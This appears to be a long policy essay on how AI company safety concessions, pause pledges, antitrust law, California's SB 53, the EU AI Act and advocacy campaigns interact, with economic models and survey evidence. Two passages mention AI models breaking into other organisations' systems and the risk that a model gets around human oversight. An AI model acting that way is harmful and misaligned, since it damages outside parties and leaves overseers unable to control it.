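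Outside pressure may have contributed to the six-week delay, but there is little sign of it. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic acted "proactively". He has an obvious reason to describe the delay as a free choice, and it followed two protest marches, Coxon's resignation and California's lawsuit against OpenAI. But the marchers had asked for a conditional pause, and nothing public ties the delay to their demand.

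It is also hard to know how much the delay actually slowed Anthropic's work. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a trick. The evaluators now embedded at Anthropic are better placed than either commenter to find out.

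### Does good practice spread?

Amodei argues that a win at one company can spread to competitors through what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, recruits and customers reward it, and competitors copy it to keep up. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards safety. He thinks this is a bad trade because even Anthropic's standards are, in his view, woefully inadequate. He also doubts some of the evidence from recruitment, because a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may praise its safety practices and so give the company they turned down a false idea of why it lost them.

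Safety frameworks are a good test of Amodei's claim because their publication dates are public. The idea came partly from METR, an outside group, and Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. The British government then asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park that November. OpenAI published its framework in December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit.

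Only those three companies had a framework when the 16 signatories promised at Seoul to each write one by February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 published theirs that month, and xAI published a draft. Nine of the 12 companies with a framework by late 2025 published it after Seoul.

The later frameworks borrowed the basic design of the first ones, but imitation explains their timing less well. Six companies are unlikely to have independently decided to follow Anthropic's example in the same month. Most of them probably published when they did because of the governments' deadline. The governments could ask for a framework because Anthropic and OpenAI had shown that a company could write one and stay competitive.

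Despite the deadline, some signatories still hadn't published by November 2025, including Mistral, IBM, Samsung and three Chinese companies, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI. DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't sign at Seoul, though both joined separate safety commitments that a Chinese industry alliance organised in December 2024. Looser terms can spread too, as OpenAI's clause about rivals with weaker safeguards suggests.

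Outside evaluators spread faster. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic committed, alone, to giving them access similar to an employee's. On 29 September OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia joined Anthropic in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checks it calls for:

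- The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during both training and deployment.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

In 17 days, a weaker version of the practice had reached all five of the American developers with the most computing power. A yearly visit from an outside auditor might satisfy the accord, whereas Anthropic had promised continuous access. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal duties. The companies also had reasons to sign apart from Anthropic's example, because several of them had admitted over the preceding summer that their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

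Both cases suggest that one company's good practice spreads quickly to its rivals when a government brings the companies together. There is less evidence that recruitment alone would spread it.

### "We will pause if the others do"

The conditional promise that Stop the AI Race demands would remove the penalty for pausing first, but its wording matters. If each company promises to pause once all the others have paused, they can all keep their promises without anyone ever pausing, because each is waiting for the rest. The promise works only if each company commits to pause once the others have agreed to, with a date on which everyone stops.

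A conditional promise also has to define "the others", the developers who must agree before it takes effect. If each developer independently has an 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all five of five developers agree is 0.8⁵, or 33%. With ten developers, it falls to 11%. In practice the decisions aren't independent, because one company's promise makes the next one easier, but requiring unanimity still lets any single developer keep the promise from taking effect. Leaving out Chinese developers makes the promise easier to trigger but less valuable.

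Companies have made conditional promises before. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a careful, well-intentioned project came close to building human-level AI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. OpenAI would have to judge both the odds and the rival's intentions, so it could probably always find a reason to keep competing.

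In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed something easier to measure. Each developer would commit not to cross common limits until developers could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone. He suggested basing the limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text and falls as models improve. Less than two weeks later Anthropic published its own loss curve, and Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that he was "responding in kind".

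That exchange is promising, because companies rarely share this kind of data. But loss has serious problems as a trigger. Kaplan notes that it does not reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A developer could stop the first stage at the limit and still improve its model considerably in the second.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could game a limit on loss. For example, a developer could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text worse, so its higher loss would make it look less capable than it was. Pachocki himself had listed the difficulty of comparing companies as one drawback. Larsen and his co-authors still think the limit would be better than nothing and could be part of a larger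 set of rules.

Somebody also has to check. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes how an auditor could verify a waiting period:

1. The developer computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and files it with the auditor.
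2. For a fixed number of days, perhaps 10 at first and up to 90 later, staff may use that version only for safety testing.
3. In an emergency, the auditor can release one named version early, for one specific purpose.

The hash proves which version the developer filed and when, without revealing the weights, but it doesn't rule out that somebody used an unfiled version, so the auditor would also need to see what the company's computers were running. Somebody would also have to decide whether a new model was capable enough for the rule to apply, and people could dispute that decision.

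### Is antitrust law an obstacle?

The main legal obstacle to AI companies coordinating how fast they develop AI in the United States is the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. Companies that agree to delay their products look a lot like a cartel restricting output, whatever their reasons.

Good intentions are a poor defence in antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on price competition among members by arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous, and said such arguments belonged in Congress. An AI company that defended a joint pause by saying the race was unsafe would be making a very similar argument.

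The risk can also depend on who is in office. In 2019 four carmakers agreed with California to meet stricter emissions standards than the Trump administration wanted. The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation, which the companies had to deal with even though the department closed it a few months later without taking action.

Antitrust law is a much weaker excuse for refusing other demands. A company can pause without an agreement, as Anthropic did. Developers can usually share safety research and agree on testing methods as long as they leave decisions about products and prices to each company. Under Pachocki's proposal, each developer would adopt the limits individually. This probably carries less risk than a signed agreement, though a court could infer an agreement if executives had negotiated the terms privately.

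Competitors may also lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict competition, because the Supreme Court has protected joint petitions to government since the 1960s. American AI companies can therefore safely ask Congress to slow them all down, but they could be sued for arranging the same slowdown among themselves. A conditional pause that began as a company promise would probably need a law or an explicit exemption before anyone could carry it out.

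Neither a concession from an American AI company nor an American law would bind China. Lifland thinks that making the risk from AI very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so a deal with China is probably necessary. Amodei also wants international coordination but puts much less weight on it. The American and Chinese governments have so far taken smaller steps, such as a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

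### Which developers do the laws cover?

A law doesn't need every company to agree to it. SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. The $500 million revenue threshold for its heavier duties includes affiliates' revenue, so xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, can't avoid those duties by counting only its own sales.

SB 53 can apply to developers headquartered outside California, but the attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no office, staff or assets in the United States.

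Efficient developers may also stay below the threshold. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, the basis for the R1 model that alarmed American investors in January 2025, used 37 billion parameters for each piece of text and trained on 14.8 trillion pieces. A standard estimate multiplies the two figures and then multiplies by six:

**6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations**

DeepSeek-V3's training compute was a third of the EU's threshold and about a thirtieth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Chinese developers have trained larger models since, but a new model could use ten times as much compute as V3 and still fall outside SB 53. The European Commission can partly close this gap in the EU by designating a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

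The EU AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based and even if the model is free. A developer based outside the EU must normally appoint a representative there. DeepSeek and Alibaba therefore have the same duties as OpenAI if they supply an equally large model to Europeans.

A developer can avoid those duties by staying out of Europe. Meta did something like this in 2024, when its licence for the image-reading Llama 3.2 models excluded companies and individuals based in the EU. Europe is a large market to give up, so the best-selling models will probably remain subject to the duties. Companies that earn little there are the most likely to leave.

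The Commission's first list of signatories to its code of practice, published in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, but no Chinese companies. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, the most important one for catastrophic risk. Meta refused to sign any of the code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Meta's refusal had limited benefit for the company because the Act still binds it and the Commission can ask it more questions. The Seoul pledge, by contrast, did not bind companies that didn't join.

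### What the laws miss

Open weights weaken every one of these rules. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and modify the model. The laws still apply to the original developer, but regulators in California and Brussels can't recall the copies. In January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people in Italy could still download the weights.

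Those who modify an open model mostly escape the rules too. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for the modified version only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, and removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that.

A company can also keep a model to itself. The laws treat internal use quite differently:

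- **SB 53** applies once a developer starts training a large enough model, whether or not it ever releases it. A large developer's framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. But nothing in the law makes a company wait before it uses a model internally.
- **The RAISE Act**, which mostly copies SB 53, should cover internal use in much the same way from January 2027.
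- **The EU AI Act** excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Its preamble also exempts a developer's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. A developer that plans to sell a model must consider risks from its development too, but one that keeps a model solely for its own research has a good argument that the Act doesn't apply.

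The EU has the strongest duties for models on sale, but a larger gap than California for models that companies keep in-house. California covers those models but requires only information about them. Neither would require the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted voluntarily.

In the table below, the SB 53 column covers the heavier duties on large developers, and the EU column covers the duties for models with systemic risk. The SB 53 column is partly a judgement based on each company's size, because developers rarely publish how much computing power they use.

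| Developer | Seoul pledge | Framework by November 2025 | White House accord, 2026 | EU code, August 2025 | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Signed | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Signed | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Signed | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Safety chapter only | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refused | Very likely | Yes, for models it offers in the EU |
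| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Signed | If it trains a large enough model | If above the threshold |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | Signed | If it trains a large enough model | If above the threshold |
| Mistral | Yes | No | No | Signed | Probably not | If above the threshold |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | No | Not on the list | Doubtful, and hard to enforce | If above the threshold and offered in the EU |
| Alibaba | No | No | No | Not on the list | Depends on compute, and hard to enforce | If above the threshold and offered in the EU |
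| DeepSeek | No | No | No | Not on the list | Doubtful, and hard to enforce | If above the threshold and offered in the EU |

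## Do company concessions help or hinder legislation?

One developer's concession can also make a law that would bind its rivals more or less likely to pass. Legislators might conclude that the companies already have the problem under control, or they might notice that one company is doing what its rivals call impractical and require it of everyone. Research on other industries supports both possibilities. Which one occurs seems to depend on how many companies make the same concession and how far the proposed law goes beyond what they have promised.

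### A firm and a regulator, each waiting for the other

Egorov and Harstad (2015), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, model a firm, an activist and a regulator who can each act at any time. The simplest version leaves out the activist. The firm would most like to do nothing, and the regulator likes that least. But both would rather have the firm regulate itself than have the government do it, because public regulation means paperwork for the firm and monitoring for the regulator. The model uses five quantities:

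- **c** is what self-regulation costs the firm each year.
- **k** is the extra yearly cost to the firm if the government regulates it.
- **s** is the yearly benefit to the regulator once the firm regulates itself.
- **q** is the regulator's extra yearly cost of doing the job itself, which is less than s.
- **r** is the discount rate, which measures how much less both sides care about later years.

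Neither side can follow a predictable plan. If the regulator were sure to act tomorrow, the firm would self-regulate today. If the firm were sure to self-regulate, the regulator would wait to avoid the effort of acting, and the firm would then face no threat of regulation. The only stable outcome is for each to act at an unpredictable moment, with a constant chance per year. The regulator's rate is γ and the firm's is φ.

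Each rate has to leave the other side indifferent between acting now and waiting. If the firm waits, it pays c + k each year, but only from the moment the regulator steps in. A cost that starts at that uncertain moment is worth γ/(γ + r) of the same cost starting today. The firm is therefore indifferent when:

**c = (c + k) × γ/(γ + r), which gives γ = rc/k**

The regulator gets s − q each year if it acts now. If it waits, it gets the full s, but only from the moment the firm gives in. It is indifferent when:

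**s − q = s × φ/(φ + r), which gives φ = r(s − q)/q**

These are the two rates in Egorov and Harstad's first proposition. To see what they imply, we can set r = 0.05, s = 10, c = 4 and k = 1, and double the regulator's extra cost from 2 to 4.

| | q = 2 | q = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's yearly rate of self-regulating (φ) | 0.2 | 0.075 |
| Regulator's yearly rate of acting (γ) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance that the outcome is public regulation | 50% | 73% |
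| Average wait for either kind | 2.5 years | 3.6 years |

Counterintuitively, public regulation becomes more likely when it is more expensive for the regulator. This is because a regulator with high costs is more willing to wait, and the firm takes advantage of this by delaying, so the regulator more often has to step in.

The delay matters more for campaigners than the percentages do. If the firm couldn't regulate itself, the regulator would act at once. In the first column, the possibility of self-regulation delays regulation of either kind by two and a half years on average. The regulator gains nothing, because the loss from waiting exactly cancels what it saves. The firm pays 4 a year instead of 5. An activist who wants the firm regulated, and doesn't mind by whom, loses about 11% of the value of immediate regulation in the first column, or 15% in the second.

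### Adding the activist

An activist in the model can't regulate companies but can start a boycott, which costs both the activist and the targeted company money. The boycott's effect depends on whether there is a regulator who might act.

Without a regulator, an activist can win only self-regulation. The firm's ability to change its own conduct then helps the activist and hurts the firm, because it makes the firm worth targeting. The Rainforest Action Network campaigned against Citigroup from 2000 to 2004 over loans to destructive mining and logging companies. Students cut up their Citibank cards, and protesters picketed executives' homes. According to Egorov and Harstad, the group was almost ready to give up when Citigroup's dealings with Enron damaged the bank's reputation and made it more eager to settle.

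With a regulator present, the advantage reverses. The ability to self-regulate now helps the firm and hurts the activist, because the firm can delay a law by holding out the hope of self-regulation. Boycotts can still help the activist, but for a different reason. In the equilibrium that Egorov and Harstad emphasise, the regulator acts faster during a boycott, while the firm gives in at the same rate with or without one. If a boycott costs the activist a tenth of what regulation would be worth, the regulator's rate in the first column rises from 0.2 to 0.245. The Nestlé boycott roughly fits this pattern, since it led to regulation instead of voluntary change. India, for example, effectively banned the company's promotions of infant formula in 2003.

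The model also predicts fewer and shorter boycotts where regulators are active. In 2010 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors overrode the mayor's veto to stop restaurants from giving away toys with unhealthy children's meals, before activists had forced McDonald's to act. McDonald's responded by charging ten cents for the toy.

Both versions of the model apply to AI, but in different jurisdictions. Congress has gone years without passing a safety law for frontier developers, so promises made in Washington have had little legislation to delay. California, New York and the EU have all shown that they will legislate. A developer that announces a new safety measure shortly before a vote on one of their bills gives legislators a reason to wait. The same announcement a year earlier, with no bill in sight, does campaigners much less harm.

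In the model, the regulator is a single decision-maker who knows everyone's costs. California's legislature and governor disagreed about SB 1047, and nobody knew what compliance would cost. The exact percentages therefore don't apply to AI, though the incentive to delay probably does.

### If the company can take it back

Egorov and Harstad assume that self-regulation is irreversible, so their model ends once the firm changes its conduct. This assumption fits a company that sells a factory or scraps a product line, but not AI companies, which have weakened or dropped several of their most important promises.

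Suppose the model is changed so that the firm drops its measures at a yearly rate λ, after which the regulator is back where it started. The regulator's condition then gives φ = (r + λ)(s − q)/q. If promises last two years on average, about as long as Anthropic's pledge to pause and OpenAI's pledge on safeguards lasted, λ is 0.5. The firm's rate in the first column would have to rise from 0.2 to 2.2. The regulator would wait only if it expected a promise within about five and a half months, rather than five years.

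A regulator who knows that promises don't last should therefore be much less patient, so a law should come sooner. In Egorov and Harstad's model, the regulator acts immediately if the firm can't make any credible promise.

Officials may not know how much a company's promise changes what it does. In their audit of the White House commitments, Wang and colleagues credited all 16 companies with joining a forum or other mechanism for sharing information, but only two had published evidence of sharing information with governments. An official who sees that all 16 joined could easily overestimate how much they share.

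The danger for campaigners is therefore that legislators or voters will treat a weak, temporary promise as a strong, permanent one. Experiments on environmental policy suggest that many people come close to doing this.

### How voluntary programmes reduced support for laws

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, measured Americans' support for six possible environmental laws, such as bans on plastic food packaging and on a class of insecticides that may harm bees. They then described a voluntary programme by the companies concerned and asked the same people again.

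The programmes included either all the companies in the industry or only half of them, and the promise was either strong or weak. One of the laws would have required every new car to reach 60 miles per gallon by 2020. Carmakers promised 50 in the strong version of the programme and 40 in the weak version, which was close to what existing rules required on average.

According to their supplementary material, the researchers ran the experiment on 1,708 members of the public, 923 government officials and two groups of activists, who were likely to want such laws. The activists were 2,374 people connected with the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, and 1,722 people who had signed a petition on climate change. The table shows the change in support on a 100-point scale. Each person considered three laws, and the ranges cover the results for the first, second and third.

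| Group | All companies, strong promise | All companies, weak promise | Half of companies, strong promise | Half of companies, weak promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audubon affiliates | −20 to −21 | −13 to −16 | −2 to −3 | −1 to −3 |
| Petition signers | −17 to −19 | −10 to −13 | −1 | 0 to +1 |
| Government officials | −11 to −12 | −7 to −10 | −2 to +1 | −2 to +1 |

Even a weak promise reduced support among committed environmentalists by 10 to 16 points when the whole industry joined, but support barely changed when only half did. The general public reacted similarly but did not distinguish between strong and weak promises. Two follow-up experiments in 2018, each with about 2,000 people, produced the same results.

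In a second survey of 608 officials, the share who supported a law fell by 3 percentage points when 75% of companies took part, by 6 points at 95%, and by 11 points at 100%. The effect therefore nearly doubled when participation rose from 95% to 100%.

This creates a problem for campaigners who want a concession to reach as many competitors as possible. These results suggest that Google publishing one model card or Anthropic delaying one training run should barely affect support for a law, but a pledge that every major developer signs could affect it considerably. The White House accord of September 2026 is the clearest example, because the leading American developers all joined it and it isn't legally binding. Companies that refuse to join help the campaign for a law. When Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice, it gave supporters of binding rules an example of why such rules were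 necessary.

The experiments probably overstate the effect in a real campaign. The researchers told people to suppose that companies would keep their word, and presented no opposing arguments. In practice, an advocacy group would point out that the last promise had lasted 16 months. Fewer than one in ten of the invited officials took part, and about three-quarters of those who did worked in local government, so they may not resemble the people who vote on AI bills. Full participation by companies is also hard to arrange. Delmas, Lyon and Maxwell (2019) note in *Understanding the Role of the Corporation in Sustainability Transitions* that some firms usually refuse to adopt the best practices voluntarily, even when the threat of regulation is serious.

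### When corporate action raises support

By contrast, Dana and Nadler (2019) found in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* that announcements by companies can increase support for legislation, though the effect depended on people's politics. They ran two studies on how people respond when companies adopt contested practices, such as selling cage-free eggs or wood from sustainable forests. Such news might make people lose interest in a law because they think the private sector is managing the problem, or it might persuade them that the problem deserves one. Dana and Nadler suggest that legislators could use corporate endorsements to win over the public.

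The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem, because the researchers asked about different laws. Dana and Nadler asked about laws requiring every company to do what some had already started doing. Malhotra and his co-authors asked about laws that went further than the companies' promises, such as a ban on plastic packaging when manufacturers had only promised to use more recycled plastic. A concession could therefore help a bill that requires the same thing but hurt one that requires more. Neither team tested this explanation directly, but California's experience fits it. SB 53, which largely wrote existing practice into law, was enacted, while the governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required much more.

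Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell, cited by Dana and Nadler, argued that tough self-regulation can also lead regulators to demand more from the firms that practise it. A developer that publishes detailed safety tests might worry about this, because the tests show officials exactly what the company can do.

It is uncertain how well any of this carries over to AI. The nearest evidence is *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries. On average, respondents preferred safety to innovation and government authority to private authority, whatever the AI was for. The researchers didn't tell respondents about a voluntary programme, so the survey can't show whether one would change their minds.

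Still, it found that people who trusted technology companies more were not significantly less likely to want regulation, which suggests that a reassuring promise might reduce support for regulation less in AI than it did in the environmental experiments. It also found that political ideology didn't affect support, so the partisan differences that Dana and Nadler found might be smaller for AI. A researcher could test both ideas cheaply by repeating the experiment that Malhotra and his co-authors ran, with safety frameworks in place of recycled plastic.

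### Voluntary promises as an argument against AI laws

Forestalling is a company's use of voluntary measures to reduce demand for a law. France, Germany and Italy attempted this for AI in November 2023, during the last weeks of negotiation over the EU AI Act. They proposed that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct and publish model cards, with no penalties at first. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany had lobbied their governments to resist binding rules for these models.

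The attempt mostly failed, because the final Act is binding, but the Act kept the idea of a code as a way for companies to show that they comply.

OpenAI tried something similar in California in August 2025, when it wrote to Newsom proposing that the state treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Both commitments were voluntary, so a developer could have met California's legal requirements through promises it had made elsewhere. Legislators accepted only a narrow version in SB 53, which lets the state recognise federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own if they are at least as strict.

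SB 53's sponsors used companies' voluntary promises to reassure legislators that the bill would burden companies very little. Without companies' existing safety frameworks, legislators would have had to decide for themselves what a developer's safety policy should contain. They had tried this in SB 1047, and opponents attacked the details for months.

Company concessions thus helped to pass a law but also limited what it required. SB 53 may also make the next law harder to pass. In Egorov and Harstad's terms, it makes self-regulation more credible, which makes a regulator more willing to wait. Opponents of a stricter bill can now say that California already enforces the companies' promises, though campaigners can answer that the companies are still free to rewrite them.

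### Why a company might want its rivals bound

Companies may oppose legislation or provide examples for it, but they could also become allies. McDonnell (2021), in *Do social movements improve corporate behavior?*, argues that policy solutions require corporate champions.

Thomas Lyon and Stephen Salant proposed a way for campaigners to create such champions. In Egorov and Harstad's summary, activists force individual firms to change so that those firms will behave differently in later lobbying. A company that has had to cut its emissions would like its competitors to do the same, so it supports a law it would once have opposed.

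Suppose an AI developer would have to spend $100 million a year to monitor its models properly. If it did this alone, it would also lose $60 million a year in business to cheaper or faster rivals.

| Situation | Yearly cost to the developer |
|---|---|
| Nobody monitors | $0 |
| The developer monitors alone | $160 million |
| A law makes everyone monitor | $100 million |

Before conceding anything, the developer lobbies against a law because it would cost the company $100 million a year. Once a campaign has made the developer start monitoring, it lobbies for the same law, which would now save it $60 million a year.

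In the first row, however, a developer that can quietly stop monitoring saves $160 million, compared with $60 million under a law. Lyon and Salant's argument therefore works only if something keeps the company from backing out, such as a contract, public attention or money already spent on equipment. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, it cited the disadvantage of pausing alone. That disadvantage should have made it want a law, and Anthropic does support some laws. But it could also remove the disadvantage by changing its own policy, without anyone else's approval.

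The best-known precedent is DuPont, which made chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. It announced it would stop producing six of the most important ones by 1999, much faster than the Montreal Protocol required. Delmas and colleagues report that this helped persuade governments to agree in June 1990 to phase the chemicals out by 2000. DuPont also led the market in substitutes, so a quick phase-out let it leave an unprofitable business and expand a profitable one. Even so, it had denied the problem until new science and pressure from Congress changed its position.

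David Vogel's research, as described by Delmas and her co-authors, found that California's environmental laws often passed because businesses disagreed, with some wanting others regulated. Farmers in the Sacramento Valley fought the mining industry over dirty water. Property developers and the tourist trade fought carmakers over smog in Los Angeles. In Vogel's account, an industry usually won such a law only when it teamed up with a citizens' group.

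### Did safety frameworks turn AI companies into supporters?

There is little evidence that the companies that published safety frameworks early were more supportive of AI laws than other companies. They should have been if Lyon and Salant's argument applied to these frameworks.

| Company | First framework | Position on SB 1047, 2024 | Position on federal preemption, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
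| Anthropic | September 2023 | Support if amended, later neutral | Against |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Opposed | In favour |
| Google | May 2024 | Opposed unless amended | In favour, with light federal rules |
| Meta | February 2025 | Opposed | In favour |

Anthropic was the first to publish a safety framework and the most favourable to legislation, as the argument predicts. After legislators made several of the changes it wanted to SB 1047, it wrote to Governor Newsom that "we believe its benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it said it wasn't certain. It then supported SB 53. But OpenAI published its framework only three months after Anthropic and opposed both bills, and Elon Musk endorsed SB 1047 before his company xAI had published one.

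The likely reason is that a framework places too little burden on a company. A company that has only written a document is at little disadvantage, so it has little reason to want a law that binds its rivals too, and SB 1047 would have brought audits and possible lawsuits. A more burdensome safety measure should have a stronger effect, and OpenAI provided a test of this in 2026.

OpenAI asked California that August to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed a year earlier. By then it had already adopted the kinds of measures it wanted the law to require. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and needed a meaningful amount of computing power. OpenAI could hardly remove them so soon after the attack on Hugging Face,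 and a law would have made its rivals face similar expense and delays.

This is close to what Lyon and Salant describe, except that an accident had the effect they attribute to activists. Campaigners had asked OpenAI for stronger safeguards for years without changing its view of SB 53.

### Is it safety or a moat?

A less flattering explanation is that OpenAI wanted to keep out competitors. Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, which sells systems for controlling AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could create a "moat" around established companies. Smaller developers would have to pay for the same staff, technology and review committees, which would slow them down. OpenAI itself told Newsom, when it opposed state rules in 2025, that large firms could absorb the costs but "early-stage teams often cannot".

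Under both explanations, OpenAI gains when its competitors' costs rise, but the explanations differ on which competitors. If California added monitoring to SB 53's heavier duties, the requirement would bind Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, which can all afford it, but not start-ups below the revenue threshold. A barrier to start-ups would become a serious concern only if the state also lowered that threshold or put the new rules among the basic duties. Campaigners can therefore check a company's proposal for protectionism by looking at whom it would cover.

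Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary, and that both could be true. DuPont profited from the phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons, and the ozone layer is recovering.

A more practical worry is that a company will ask only for rules it already follows. OpenAI asked for monitoring and cybersecurity, which were sensible requests but also areas where it had just spent money. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, it did not ask for the yearly independent audits or the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases that SB 1047 had contained. The timing also suggests that OpenAI wanted to look responsible, since regulators and investors were watching it closely. A company that proposes new rules also has some influence over their content.

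### Campaigning over a company's position on a bill

Campaigners can also target a company's lobbying by demanding that the company stop opposing a bill or start supporting it. This combines the two routes, since one company's concession could help pass a law that binds all of its competitors.

Current and former employees led the main attempts during the fight over SB 1047. In August 2024 two researchers who had resigned from OpenAI, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, criticised the company's opposition in a letter to Newsom and legislators. They pointed out that Sam Altman had repeatedly called for AI regulation but now opposed an actual bill. On 9 September more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged Newsom in a letter to sign the bill. They wrote that their companies could feasibly test for severe harms and put reasonable safeguards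 in place.

Neither letter succeeded. OpenAI, Google and Meta kept their positions, and Newsom vetoed the bill 20 days after the second letter. The employees did weaken the argument that the required tests were impractical, because the people who would have had to run them said they could. But they addressed the governor and did not threaten their employers. Employees who said they would stay only if their company changed its position would have been harder to ignore.

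Johnston's rule is that a company concedes when resisting would cost it more, so campaigners should often be able to get a company to stop lobbying against a bill. Suppose a law would cost a developer $50 million, and the developer's lobbying reduces the chance of passage by 10 percentage points. Giving up the lobbying then costs it $5 million on average, no more than the safety report in the earlier example. If the company thinks its opposition will decide the outcome, the cost is closer to the full $50 million, and it will resist much harder. Campaigners therefore have a better chance early in a bill's life than in the week when the governor is deciding whether to sign it.

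A company can also drop its public opposition to a bill while trade associations or political funds linked to it keep fighting the bill. New York's RAISE Act drew opposition from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, and from Tech:NYC, which also represents Microsoft. OpenAI could become neutral on a bill without affecting Leading the Future, the political fund Greg Brockman helped set up. A useful demand would cover the trade associations a company funds and, as far as the company can influence it, its executives' political spending. Lobbying registers make part of this easy to check, since companies in California must report which bills they lobby on.

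Pressuring a company directly and through government at the same time may be less effective than it sounds. Hiatt and colleagues' study of American oil and gas firms, *Organizational Responses to Public and Private Politics* (2019), found that firms under more pressure from activists responded less to pressure through government, and vice versa. The firms may have had limited attention, or may have felt that they had already done their part. An AI company that has just agreed to publish its safety tests might likewise feel entitled to oppose the next bill. Campaigners can reduce that risk by asking the company to support the bill as part of the original concession.

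Seeking corporate support can also weaken a bill. Legislators weakened SB 1047 in August 2024 partly to satisfy Anthropic, which then sent a letter that stopped short of endorsing it. Before weakening a bill, its sponsors could ask the company to commit in writing to supporting the amended text.

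## How have advocacy groups divided their effort, and why?

Few advocacy groups have the resources to pursue both approaches fully, and most of the money goes to influencing governments. The groups that mainly press companies are small or rely on volunteers.

Harris had found no sustained, staffed pressure on companies in 2023. Johnston's Midas Project began applying it in 2024, but with very little money. In a funding appeal late that year, it reported that Johnston was its only full-time employee and that its first few months' work had cost less than $25,000. It had about $50,000 in the bank and in pending grants, and was seeking another $119,000, mainly to hire a co-founder and a campaigner.

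Groups that work on laws can raise far more. Public First Action, a political group that favours AI safeguards, launched a $15 million project to win support from Republicans, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). That is more than 100 times what Johnston was asking for.

| Group | Main target | Size | Recent work |
|---|---|---|---|
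| The Midas Project | Companies | 1 full-time employee in late 2024 | Accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53, September 2026 |
| ControlAI | Legislators | Wants $50 million a year | Briefing Canadian legislators, 2025–26 |
| Encode | Legislators | 3 full-time staff in October 2025 | Disputed OpenAI's reading of its framework, February 2026 |
| Other sponsors of SB 1047 and SB 53 | Legislators | No figure | SB 53 became law, September 2025 |
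| Public First Action | Voters and legislators | $15 million for one project | Courting Republicans, July 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute | Both | Received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021 | Graded nine companies, July 2026 |
| PauseAI | Both | Mostly volunteers | Parliamentarians' letter to Google DeepMind, August 2025 |
| AI Now Institute | Governments, with pressure from workers | No figure | Published a plan for organising against AI companies, 2025 |
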